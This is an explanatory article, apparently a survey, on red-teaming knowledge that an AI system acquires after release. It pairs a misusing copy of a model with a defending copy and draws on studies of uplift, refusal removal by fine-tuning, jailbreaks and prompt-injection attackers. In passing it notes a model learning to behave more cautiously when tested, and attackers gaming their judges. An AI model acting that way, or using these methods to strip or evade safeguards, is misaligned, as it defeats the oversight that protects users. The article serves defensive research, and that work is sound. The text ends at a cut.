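# Red-teaming new knowledge with a misusing copy and a defending copy of the same model

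## What the method is and why new knowledge has to be tested

Red-teaming new knowledge with a misusing copy and a defending copy is a method for keeping AI systems safe as they continue to learn after release. When a system gains a piece of knowledge, one copy of its model (the misusing copy) searches for ways a person could use that knowledge to cause harm. A second copy (the defending copy) proposes restrictions on who can obtain the knowledge, in what form, or for what purpose. People then accept, change or reject each proposal. The two copies start as the same model and behave differently only because of their training or instructions. The restrictions apply to the system's knowledge base, which consists of the documents it can retrieve and the memory it writes for itself.

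In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2025) trace the term red-teaming to simulations that the United States military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. A red team plays the adversary and tries to compromise a system, while a blue team works to close the gaps. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use red-teaming to find out how someone could get harmful output from a model. Verma and colleagues compare ordinary evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. In the two-copy method, one copy of a model acts as the red team and another as the blue team, and both work on whatever the system has just learned.

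### One new item through the cycle

A hypothetical example shows the order of the steps. A museum runs an assistant that uses a store of documents to answer questions from staff and visitors. Someone adds the maintenance calendar for the gallery alarms. The calendar is accurate, and the facilities team needs it.

The misusing copy has the same access as a user of the assistant. Its task is to find misuse routes, which are sequences of steps someone could take to cause harm with the available knowledge. It combines the calendar with floor plans and opening hours that the store already held, and finds a night when a thief would face one fewer alarm. No single document contains that plan, so a reviewer who read only the calendar could easily have approved it.

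A judge then decides which attempts succeeded. The judge can be a program, another model or a person, and it needs a fixed standard, for example that the plan names a gallery and a night and has both right. The misusing copy makes its attempts with the calendar in the store and again without it. Suppose that 22 of 40 attempts succeed with the calendar and 3 of 40 without. Write A(K) for the attack success rate on the knowledge base K, and A(K + d) for the rate once the new item d has joined it. The uplift, meaning the rise in the attacker's success that is due to the new item, is then

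A(K + d) − A(K) = 22/40 − 3/40 = 47.5 percentage points.

Without the subtraction, we would attribute to the calendar thefts that the floor plans alone made possible. Verma and colleagues similarly say that in some cases the harm that matters is what a model adds to the results of an online search.

The defending copy reads the routes that worked and drafts a restriction that lets facilities staff retrieve the maintenance dates and tells everyone else only that maintenance is due this month. Deleting the calendar would stop the facilities team as well as the thief. Blocking legitimate uses along with harmful ones in this way is over-restriction. The museum's head of security, who makes the decision, accepts the narrower proposal and adds the conservators to the list of people who can retrieve the dates, because they have to be present when engineers open a display case. That requirement had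 not been written down in the store, so neither copy had access to it.

After the change, the misusing copy attacks the knowledge base again, and the judge checks whether the success rate has fallen towards the 3 in 40 from before the calendar was added. The retest should also include ordinary staff questions, because an assistant that refused everything would pass a test made only of attacks. The attack routes that once worked stay on file for later tests, a practice that *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends to makers of regulated products. Under this approach, testers or automated adversaries explore freely, and the organisation turns some of their successful attacks into regression tests, which it can repeat after later changes to check whether an old fault has returned.

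### Training a copy, and where knowledge sits

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples to adapt the model to a task. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Chatbot developers commonly have people give the scores. In the two-copy method, the misusing copy could score when the judge counts an attack as a success, and the defending copy could score when a restriction stops the attack and legitimate users still get their answers. Fine-tuning can evidently produce a misusing copy, since *Illusory Safety* reports that released models complied with most harmful requests after being fine-tuned.

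Knowledge can be stored in a model's weights, in documents, or in written memory. A search program retrieves documents and adds them to the model's input when a question calls for them. Written memory consists of notes that an agent, a model that acts through software tools, can save in one session and read in the next. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, divides these categories slightly differently, by how long learning lasts. What a system learns within a single conversation is lost when the session ends. Changes to the weights persist across sessions, as does an external store, which in their scheme includes both retrieved documents and memory.

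Knowledge is harder to restrict once it is in a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The museum can hide its calendar from visitors in an afternoon. If the assistant had learned the dates through a training update, the museum would have to reject the update, go back to an earlier version of the model, or screen the model's answers with safeguards outside the model.

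### How a safety test goes out of date

Current safety testing relies on developers freezing a model's weights after training, so that the model they release is the same one they tested. With continual learning, a model keeps learning from experience while people use it, so it stops being the model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for good reasons, and it becomes more knowledgeable about exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal mostly turn out to be legitimate, so it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise the style of a test and behave more cautiously during one. These changes can happen without an attacker, and they leave the original test report out of date.

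A post on the forum LessWrong, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, reaches the same conclusion. Safety work has so far been the last step in shaping a model before release, but a model that learns continually keeps changing afterwards. Testers can now put a model through thousands of automated scenarios, but they will struggle to do the same for a system with months of memory. They could fabricate a memory of the right size, but it would be much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. Filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training text also becomes less effective, because the system can later read what the filter removed.

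How serious these problems are depends on whether people can read the updates. If a system stores what it learns as text, a filter can inspect what the system retained, and an operator can remove it. Weight changes usually allow neither. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will suffice for systems whose updates are readable and can only change them to a limited degree from the version that testers saw. A slight drawback of the two-copy method is that it works best on readable documents and memories, where the underlying problem is mildest.

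It is also fair to object that the worst case has not happened yet. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, observed in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself from everyday use, although Cursor was already updating a specialised coding model several times a day. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) treats continual learning as a possibility for regulators to prepare for. According to the Oxford post, continual learning at scale is also some way off for the leading models. The argument about weights is therefore mostly a forecast.

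A model with frozen weights can still do new things when someone gives it new material. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this effect "asset gain", meaning added capability from assets that the developer and testers did not have. They have in mind classified data and government expertise, and they admit that the size of the effect is hard to estimate from outside. They cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. The definition also fits a company's private files, which could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

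A new item can be dangerous without looking dangerous. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark in which truthful memories about a user weakened a model's safeguards by making a harmful request seem legitimate. Standard lists of risks can also miss the relevant danger. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) reports on a pilot workshop in which experts examined a system for detecting disease outbreaks. They found that the system was more likely to be misused through attacks that flood it with false alarms or destroy confidence in it than through the design of pathogens, which had been the focus of public debate about AI and biology. One workshop is weak evidence, but it favours testing the new item itself over rerunning a general checklist.

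Deciding how often to test is harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues would ideally test a system after every step of learning, but they concede that this is infeasible when updates are frequent and differ from user to user. They would instead map the paths along which a system might develop and forecast where it is heading. A museum that adds a few documents a week can run the full cycle for each. A service that writes memories for millions of people cannot send every note to a human reviewer, so a filter that takes less effort has to select which notes deserve attention. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that drift can stay hidden even in a complete log of updates if the criterion used to select the updates has also drifted. A defending copy that learns from the same stream as the system would be exposed to this risk. *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* recommends red-teaming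 for as long as a model remains in use, because any new model that someone else releases could create new risks. An item that passed one test may therefore fail a later one even if nothing in the store has changed.

### Misuse by a person, misbehaviour by a model

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse, it is a user who deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, while in misalignment it is the AI, which knowingly causes harm the developer did not intend. The two-copy method addresses misuse. Its misusing copy plays a human thief or fraudster, and the restrictions limit what people can get out of the system. Although the two dangers can combine, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it, restricting who may read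 a calendar does not change a model's aims.

Shah and colleagues also recommend the method's basic step, in which developers try to misuse their own systems, without causing real harm, to see how far they get. They caution that a failed attempt doesn't prove a system is safe, because an outsider may put in far more effort. To compensate, they would give the red team advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce shared blind spots. Using two copies of one model conflicts with that advice, because the copies probably have many of the same blind spots.

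The method also differs from the document checks that many systems already have. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) uses a guard to check a store of runbooks, the step-by-step guides that engineers follow when computer systems fail, for documents that contain planted instructions instead of information. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, lists related measures, such as removing executable content and labelling each passage with how far to trust its source. These checks protect the system from bad documents. The museum's calendar would pass them because it is genuine and contains no hidden command, but it would still be useful to the thief.

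### Which parts exist

Nobody appears to have published the whole method, as a design or as a working system. The closest work is a position paper, *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It describes a continual loop in which an attacker model generates threats, a verifier decides whether the system's response was unsafe, and two defending models, a fast filter and a slower model that reasons about harder cases, learn from the result. Incidents from real use feed back into the attacker.

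Sun and colleagues support the loop with a proof by induction. If some early version of the system meets a set of safety conditions, and a training process exists that turns any version meeting them into a next version that also does, then every later version meets them. The logic is sound, but whether such a training process exists is nearly everything one would want to know. The loop trains its defenders to respond more safely, whereas the defending copy in the two-copy method drafts restrictions on stored knowledge for a person to approve. Sun and colleagues expect safety methods that depend on human involvement to become untenable as systems approach superintelligence.

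Researchers have built several parts of this method separately. The best developed is training an attacker and a defender against each other, mostly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that an agent will read. *CoER* (2026) starts both sides from the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, so it closely matches the method's misusing and defending copies. In *CoDeL* (2026), the attacker's success rate fell from 0.294 to 0.032 over ten rounds of joint training. OpenAI also hardened GPT-5.6 against *GPT-Red* (2026), a broadly similar automated attacker. All three protect an agent's obedience to its proper user. It is an open question whether the approach also works when that user is the one misusing the model.

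*DoppelVet* (2026) is also a working example of testing an item before a system keeps it. It covers agents that rewrite their own programs and memories, where a harmful update and a safe one can look identical to the agent's usual checker. It constructs an alternative update that the checker cannot distinguish from the candidate, runs both from the same starting state and compares the results. Over ten generations of self-updating, the share of runs that declined in safety fell from 30.39% to 0.43%. The comparison catches updates that make the agent behave worse, which is a different fault from knowledge that helps a bad user.

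*VerificAgent* (2025) tested human review of an agent's memory on a small scale. Of 60 attempts to plant a harmful entry, 13 got past both automated checks, and human reviewers removed all 13. Some of those entries were plainly bad advice, such as never asking permission before deleting old versions of files, so the reviewers had an easier task than a head of security judging a document that her own staff need.

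The defending copy has the weakest precedent. *SafeScientist* (2025) includes a sample discussion among AI agents planning a research project, in which a defence agent recommends staff training and an ethics review while a malicious agent argues for lighter safeguards. The discussion is an illustration and does not measure how good the proposals are. Nobody appears to have built a defending copy that reads a successful misuse route and drafts a restriction on the knowledge base for a person to decide on.

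## Building the copy that looks for misuse

Developers already privately train models to misbehave to learn how much harm a determined person could do with them, so the misusing copy has closer precedents than the defending copy. The builder must choose the copy's starting weights, its goals, what it may see and do, how many attempts it gets, and who or what judges its success. A careless choice can change the measured danger of a new piece of knowledge more than the knowledge itself does.

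### Starting weights

The simplest option is to tell the released model to look for misuse. This often fails because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it would not answer. In an uplift test, a copy like this would score zero both with and without the new item, so the item would look safe only because the copy had refused to answer.

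A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safety training, sometimes makes the model comply. However, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which jailbreaks that made models more willing typically made their answers much worse, so a misusing copy that relied on one would probably understate the danger. A helpful-only model is a better starting point because it follows instructions without refusing and can keep most of its ability. A developer can get one by saving a version from before the safety training or by fine-tuning the model afterwards to remove the refusals.

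Removing them is not difficult. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in California, fine-tuned a DeepSeek model and the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune. They report that before this training the models refused almost every request in a test of harmful compliance, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards they all scored above 80%. OpenAI and Anthropic screened customers' training data, but this did not prevent the change. A misusing copy is therefore easy to make and risky to leave unsecured.

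Fine-tuning can also damage a model's other abilities. When Murphy and colleagues gave four fine-tuned OpenAI models a broad test of knowledge, three scored about as well as before and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse. A builder should run the same comparison on a new misusing copy, because a weakened copy will miss routes that a competent thief would find.

### OpenAI's misusing version of gpt-oss

A helpful-only copy is willing to help with misuse but may not be good at it. OpenAI went further and trained a copy of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. This is the closest published example of a deliberately misusing copy. In that study, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and computing time worth millions of dollars, who could retrain a published model but not build a similar one from scratch.

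OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on a general test of scientific reasoning. OpenAI then trained a biology version on specialist question sets, with access to a web browser, and a cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked web pages that contained solutions.

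The biology version improved a good deal, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it knew more. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below "High" risk, the level at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lost on the others. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

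The cybersecurity version barely improved. Its gain on the professional challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so refusals weren't hiding any ability. Most failures came from ordinary problems such as poor time management, trouble with tools, and giving up too early on a promising approach.

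According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI released gpt-oss and kept the fine-tuned versions private.

The experiment measured what a new model adds to the models already available, while the two-copy method measures what a new document adds to a knowledge base. Both compare against what attackers had before. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. But OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model for misuse, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. That error is on the safer side, but a similarly uneven comparison in a test of a document could easily hide a danger.

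### What the copy may see and do

The misusing copy should play a museum visitor, who cannot retrain the museum's assistant. It should therefore attack the assistant the museum actually runs, with its refusals and access rules in place. Removing the misusing copy's own refusals makes it as willing as a criminal, but should not make the assistant it attacks easier to misuse.

*GPT-Red*, OpenAI's automated attacker for prompt injection, has a limited set-up of this kind. OpenAI started it from GPT-5.5. It can change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unimportant files, but no privileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where its attack will go. It can also query the defender a limited number of times. It writes a draft attack to a file and calls a tool that runs the defender on the draft and returns what the defender did, with feedback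 from judges. The attacker can then edit the draft and try again, and only the version it finally submits counts.

The query tool allows sequential refinement, in which each attempt builds on the last. OpenAI compared this with independent attempts by having a helpful-only model, with no further training, try to make a defender break its instructions. For the same number of queries, sequential refinement succeeded more often, most clearly when that number was large. In one example, GPT-Red found a secret PIN by repeatedly splitting the possible numbers into groups and ruling groups out, which is impossible if every attempt starts afresh. Sequential refinement should also help a copy that explores a store of documents, since an answer about floor plans affects which question is worth asking next, but nobody appears to have tested this.

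OpenAI also rejects attacks that would not be possible in reality. Programs and language models check each attack against the rules, and an invalid one earns no reward. Jailbreaks go through two extra filters. One removes attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation. The other removes attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation. Both filters would be useful for testing a knowledge base. If the misusing copy's question already contains the alarm dates, a correct answer does not show that the store revealed them. A route that needs a facilities manager's login is also invalid if the attacker is supposed to be a visitor.

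Giving the copy more access than a real attacker would have can still be useful because it speeds up the search. GPT-Red, for example, sometimes receives the full record of the defender's run, including the probabilities the defender assigned to each word fragment, which an outsider would rarely get. But extra access also turns up routes that no visitor could follow. A sensible compromise is to let the copy search the whole store, then have it repeat any successful route with only a visitor's access.

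The copy that looks for misuse can practice on a simulation instead of the live system. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a simulation of an office vending machine run by an AI agent. GPT-Red had three objectives, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It refined its messages in the simulation and then achieved all three objectives against the real machine. A museum could similarly run most of the attempts in a simulation, away from its staff and visitors.

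### Goals, budget and uplift

An instruction to find something harmful is too vague to score. In *GPT-Red*'s training, each attack had a specific objective suited to the task and the available tools. *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* formalizes the objective as a function r, where r(o) = 1 if the output o is what the adversary wanted and 0 otherwise. The museum's standard, a plan with the right gallery and night, fits this form.

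With a goal in place, the uplift of a new item k is

U(k) = P(success with K and k) − P(success with K alone).

K is the existing knowledge, P is a probability, and success means the copy reaches its goal at least once within its budget. The calendar example in the previous section is the special case where each run has a budget of one attempt.

The museum will probably want to test several goals, and it should report the uplift for each. Suppose the calendar adds 47.5 percentage points to one goal and nothing to nineteen others. The average uplift is then only about 2.4 points, which looks harmless even though one gallery has a serious problem.

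The builder has to use the same attacker with and without k. If a stronger model attacks when the calendar is present, the difference in success will partly reflect the difference in skill. The attacker must also start each run fresh, because a copy that carries over notes on the calendar from an earlier run is no longer working from K alone. Training updates are harder to handle because the misusing copy and the system begin as the same model, so an update to one could easily reach the other. The builder has to freeze the attacker before the update and use that version against the system both before and after.

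The copy also has to get the same number of attempts with the new item as without it. Suppose each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success whether or not the item is there. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 64% for twenty. If the copy gets twenty attempts with the item and ten without, the measured uplift will be 24 percentage points even though the item contributes nothing.

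Even with equal budgets, the size of the budget affects the answer. Suppose a new item raises the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 30%:

| Attempts per run | Success with K and k | Success with K alone | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 2.0% | 28.0 points |
| 10 | 97.2% | 18.3% | 78.9 points |
| 100 | almost 100% | 86.7% | 13.3 points |

With a hundred attempts, the attacker usually succeeds without the item, so most of the uplift disappears. But the item still saves the attacker a lot of work, which can matter in practice. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional cybersecurity challenges. They thought a well-resourced attacker working offline might be able to make that many tries, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A thief who has to question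 a museum's assistant a hundred times would probably be deterred too, provided someone reads the logs.

It is therefore better to report uplift over a range of budgets than as a single number. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents solved around 8% of narrow cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On one long exercise, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. Larger budgets did not help on a healthcare test, where every model reached its limit within the usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work. This probably applies to a misusing copy that can verify each guess against the museum's documents.

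Testers also need enough runs to distinguish uplift from chance. The calendar's 22 successes in 40, against 3 in 40, have a margin of error of about 17 points at the 95% level, so the uplift is clearly real. A rise from 5% to 10% would be much harder to establish, because it would take about 210 independent runs in each arm just to reduce the margin to five points. Refinements within a single run do not count as separate runs, because each depends on the one before.

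### Who judges success

A judge that makes mistakes will distort the uplift. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share f of failed attacks and misses a share m of successful ones, equally in both arms. If the true success rate is P, the measured rate is f + (1 − f − m)P. Subtracting one arm from the other cancels the first f and leaves

measured uplift = (1 − f − m) × U(k).

If the judge has false positive and false negative rates of 10%, a true uplift of 50 points would appear as 40, which is tolerable. It is worse if the judge makes more mistakes in one arm, for example because a plan with an exact date looks more convincing. Checking facts against the documents and hiding from the judge whether the new item was present both help.

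Training makes the problem worse, because an attacker rewarded by a judge will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. During the GPT-Red research, one defender had instructions never to output Unicode symbols. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues describe an automated attacker that rewrote a harmful request as a mostly harmless one, and the judge still gave the answer a high harmfulness score. They also trained a DeepSeek model that scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but when they read its answers, they found it had stopped reasoning and the quality had dropped badly. So someone has to read a sample of the successes, even when the scores are high.

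Who does the rest of the judging usually depends on cost. *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* used GPT-4 to assess 12,000 outputs because security experts would have been too expensive. The researchers left GPT-4 out of the models under test, since language models tend to favour their own output. For the same reason, a third copy of the museum's model would be a poor judge.

The standard for judging the results should also be set before they come in. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One recommendation was to set clear criteria for calling a model High risk. OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but METR (2025) reports that it did not share them or the reasoning behind them,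 so outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to that rating. A museum can avoid this by writing down how much uplift would justify a restriction before the misusing copy starts.

### One new item among ten thousand documents

The calendar became dangerous only in combination with the floor plans and opening hours, but nobody can test every combination. If a store already holds n documents, a new one forms n new pairs and n(n − 1)/2 new groups of three. For 10,000 documents, this comes to 10,000 pairs and

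10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 triples.

At one second per triple, the check would take about 579 days for a single new document. Larger groups are far more numerous.

A random sample of those triples would probably miss the dangerous ones. If there were five, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. The misusing copy has to search selectively, and the most promising way is to work backwards from a goal. For example, a thief needs to know where an object is, when nobody will be there, and which alarms will be off. The copy can look for documents that contain each of these facts and then check whether the new item supplies a missing one. This reduces millions of combinations to a few dozen searches, but it misses routes to unexpected goals.

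Builders can estimate how much the search misses by planting harmless test cases. In each case, they could split the clues to an invented treasure's location across three invented documents, add the third document after the other two, and check whether the copy combines them to find the location. A copy that solves only four of ten test cases will probably miss many real routes to misuse too.

Combinations also make it harder to tell which document to blame. If a theft needs both the floor plans and the calendar, whichever document the museum adds second gets all the uplift. U(k) shows that a new item has completed a misuse route, but the best document to restrict may be one that has been in the store for years.

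### Why a failed attack proves little

A misusing copy may fail because the knowledge is harmless or because the copy is bad at misusing it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and poor elicitation makes the knowledge look safer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out gpt-oss's full ability. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, their tools were basic, and further pre-training on material that OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more capable. OpenAI used some of its best methods and a large budget, so a museum with a small team will probably fall further short.

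Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that standard tests can give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Their framework, which the AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.AI, requires companies to test a powerful model under hostile fine-tuning before publishing its weights. Such tests bring the estimate closer to the worst case but do not establish it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously when attackers can realistically tamper with a model.

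Testers can at least find out why a copy failed. METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability, since a fine-tuned model may still hold back on some requests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a description of a similar check at Anthropic. Another Claude model searched 1,000 transcripts from the company's tests of dangerous capabilities, including some from a helpful-only version, for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort. Testers can also give the copy a planted document that plainly makes a goal easier. If the copy cannot exploit that document, its failure with the real one is very weak evidence that the real one is safe.

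### Attackers who use several models

A real attacker can use several models. *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* describes an adversary who, at each step, picks any available model, prompts it, and uses the output in the next step. The adversary wins if some output meets the goal within a fixed number of rounds. If the only models available are copies of one model, this reduces to ordinary single-model misuse. A misusing copy that works alone therefore tests the easiest case for a defender.

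The researchers tested this with 300 tasks that called for code containing a deliberate security flaw. A capable model that refused harmful requests wrote secure code, and a weaker, more compliant model then added the flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases, even when it did the task in two parts. Together they succeeded in 42.7%. The gain therefore came from combining one model's skill with the other's compliance, not from splitting the task. The gain varied a lot between pairs. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, succeeded in 25.3% of cases alone and 31.3% with Claude 3 Opus.

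These models date from 2023 and 2024, and language models wrote the tasks and scored the results, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the jump. The problem has probably grown since then. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that advanced open models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, so the partner model that complies with harmful requests no longer has to be weak.

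The models don't have to work on the same task. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked a well-protected model only for harmless answers in fields close to a dangerous one, so no individual request gave it a reason to refuse. They then fine-tuned an open model on those answers. In tests involving hazardous chemistry, this closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted leading model.

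A visitor to the museum could get a plan much more simply by asking the assistant about opening hours, the layout of a gallery and this month's maintenance, then having another model at home combine the answers. The assistant would never produce a plan, and its logs would contain only three reasonable questions. To catch this, the misusing copy needs access to at least one outside model, and the judge has to score the finished plan instead of the assistant's replies. The outside model must be available in both arms of the test, or the measured effect of the calendar will include the outside model's contribution.

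## Ways to restrict knowledge and how well they hold

When the misusing copy finds a route from the museum's documents to a theft, the museum can close it by changing the document store or the knowledge stored in the model. Changes to the model are harder, and some require training a new one. Both kinds of change often fail because the knowledge is also available elsewhere.

### Restricting stored documents

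The simplest restriction is to delete the document. This suits only documents that nobody needs, and the museum needs its calendar. If the museum deletes the calendar by mistake, it can restore it from a backup. Deletion fails when the information survives elsewhere, such as in a summary that the assistant saved to its memory before anyone noticed the danger.

Redaction removes part of a document. The museum could replace each maintenance date with just the month, which is enough for most staff, and store the original elsewhere. But the redactor has to guess which details matter. If the calendar still names the engineers, and a sign-in sheet shows when those engineers are due, anyone who can read both can work out the dates.

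Role-based access control leaves the document intact and limits who can retrieve it. An administrator can reverse the restriction by changing a permission. Facilities staff keep their access, but people whose official role doesn't match their work lose access they need, such as the conservators whom the defending copy left off its list.

The safest place to check roles is the database itself. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieved documents, describes a test in which several organisations shared one database. When the database checked permissions on every record, the share of searches that leaked another organisation's records fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a drop from about two leaks to none, which could be luck, so the better reason to trust this design is that a model cannot reveal a document it never receives. The design still depends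 on accurate labels, because if somebody files the alarm calendar under general information, the database will give it to everyone.

A role check also doesn't prevent leaks through authorised users. If a facilities manager asks the assistant to draft a public notice, the assistant could include the dates. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of systems that retrieve documents for a language model, says that role checks do little against prompt injection, because the hidden commands can be in a document that everyone may read. The review therefore recommends controls over the whole process of retrieving and answering.

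Some systems also check the question itself. With such a filter, a conservator could find out when engineers will visit her own gallery but not get a list for the whole building. *ARBITER* (2025) uses a chain of language-model checks to decide whether a user's role permits an answer. On invented roles and a set of test documents, it was right 85% of the time, but that score does not separate leaks from wrongful refusals. ARBITER uses models that a company can run on its own machines, so a larger model might do better. Even so, a question filter seems more useful as a second check than as a replacement for permissions in the database. An operator can adjust the filter or switch it off at any time. Users may notice it, though, because access and privacy controls commonly make systems slower, less useful or worse at finding documents, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*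 (2026).

### Refusals leave the knowledge in place

To restrict knowledge in a model's weights, developers usually rely on refusal training and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers). Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that neither changes what the model knows, so a jailbreak can still reach that knowledge. Both can also block harmless requests.

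*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between suppressing a capability and removing it. A model still has a suppressed capability, and the right attack can bring it back. The distinction is useful but hard to apply, because some methods meant to remove a capability turn out only to suppress it. The practical test is how much work it takes to recover the knowledge.

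### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. A classifier then examined each training document that contained at least two of those terms. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

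The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), and tested them on WMDP, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models did not see the four possible answers side by side, those trained on filtered data did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is over ten times better than safeguards added after pretraining. The attack was still small, since each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain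 only harmless substitutes for dangerous information.

Filtering withholds the knowledge from everyone, including biologists with a good reason to use it. Filters also remove harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% when it caught 98% of its targets, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A developer can restore the missing knowledge only by training the model further on it.

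Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later filtered more finely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, their models lost less other knowledge than with document filtering. In their largest models, token filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute.

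In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with active suppression, also using medicine. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they take one step in the opposite direction, which makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical text that the filter removed. They then count how many tokens of medical papers the model must train on before its loss (its error in predicting text) falls to that of an unfiltered model. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This ratio grew with model size, from about 3 at 113 million parameters to 20 at 1 billion. Loss on general text hardly changed, but performance on biology fell more than it did with filtering alone.

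The two million tokens can't be compared directly with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* because the studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi count the tokens a model needs to predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered one does, and a model can probably pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers well before it learns the facts. In a longer attack, their suppressed model remained worse at medical questions than the filtered one. The comparisons within each study are therefore more informative than the token counts.

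All of these models are small by current standards. Filtering also has to happen before the model learns. A system that learns through training updates could screen each new document before the update. This would take far less compute than training a new model, but it would not remove anything the model had already learned.

### Unlearning

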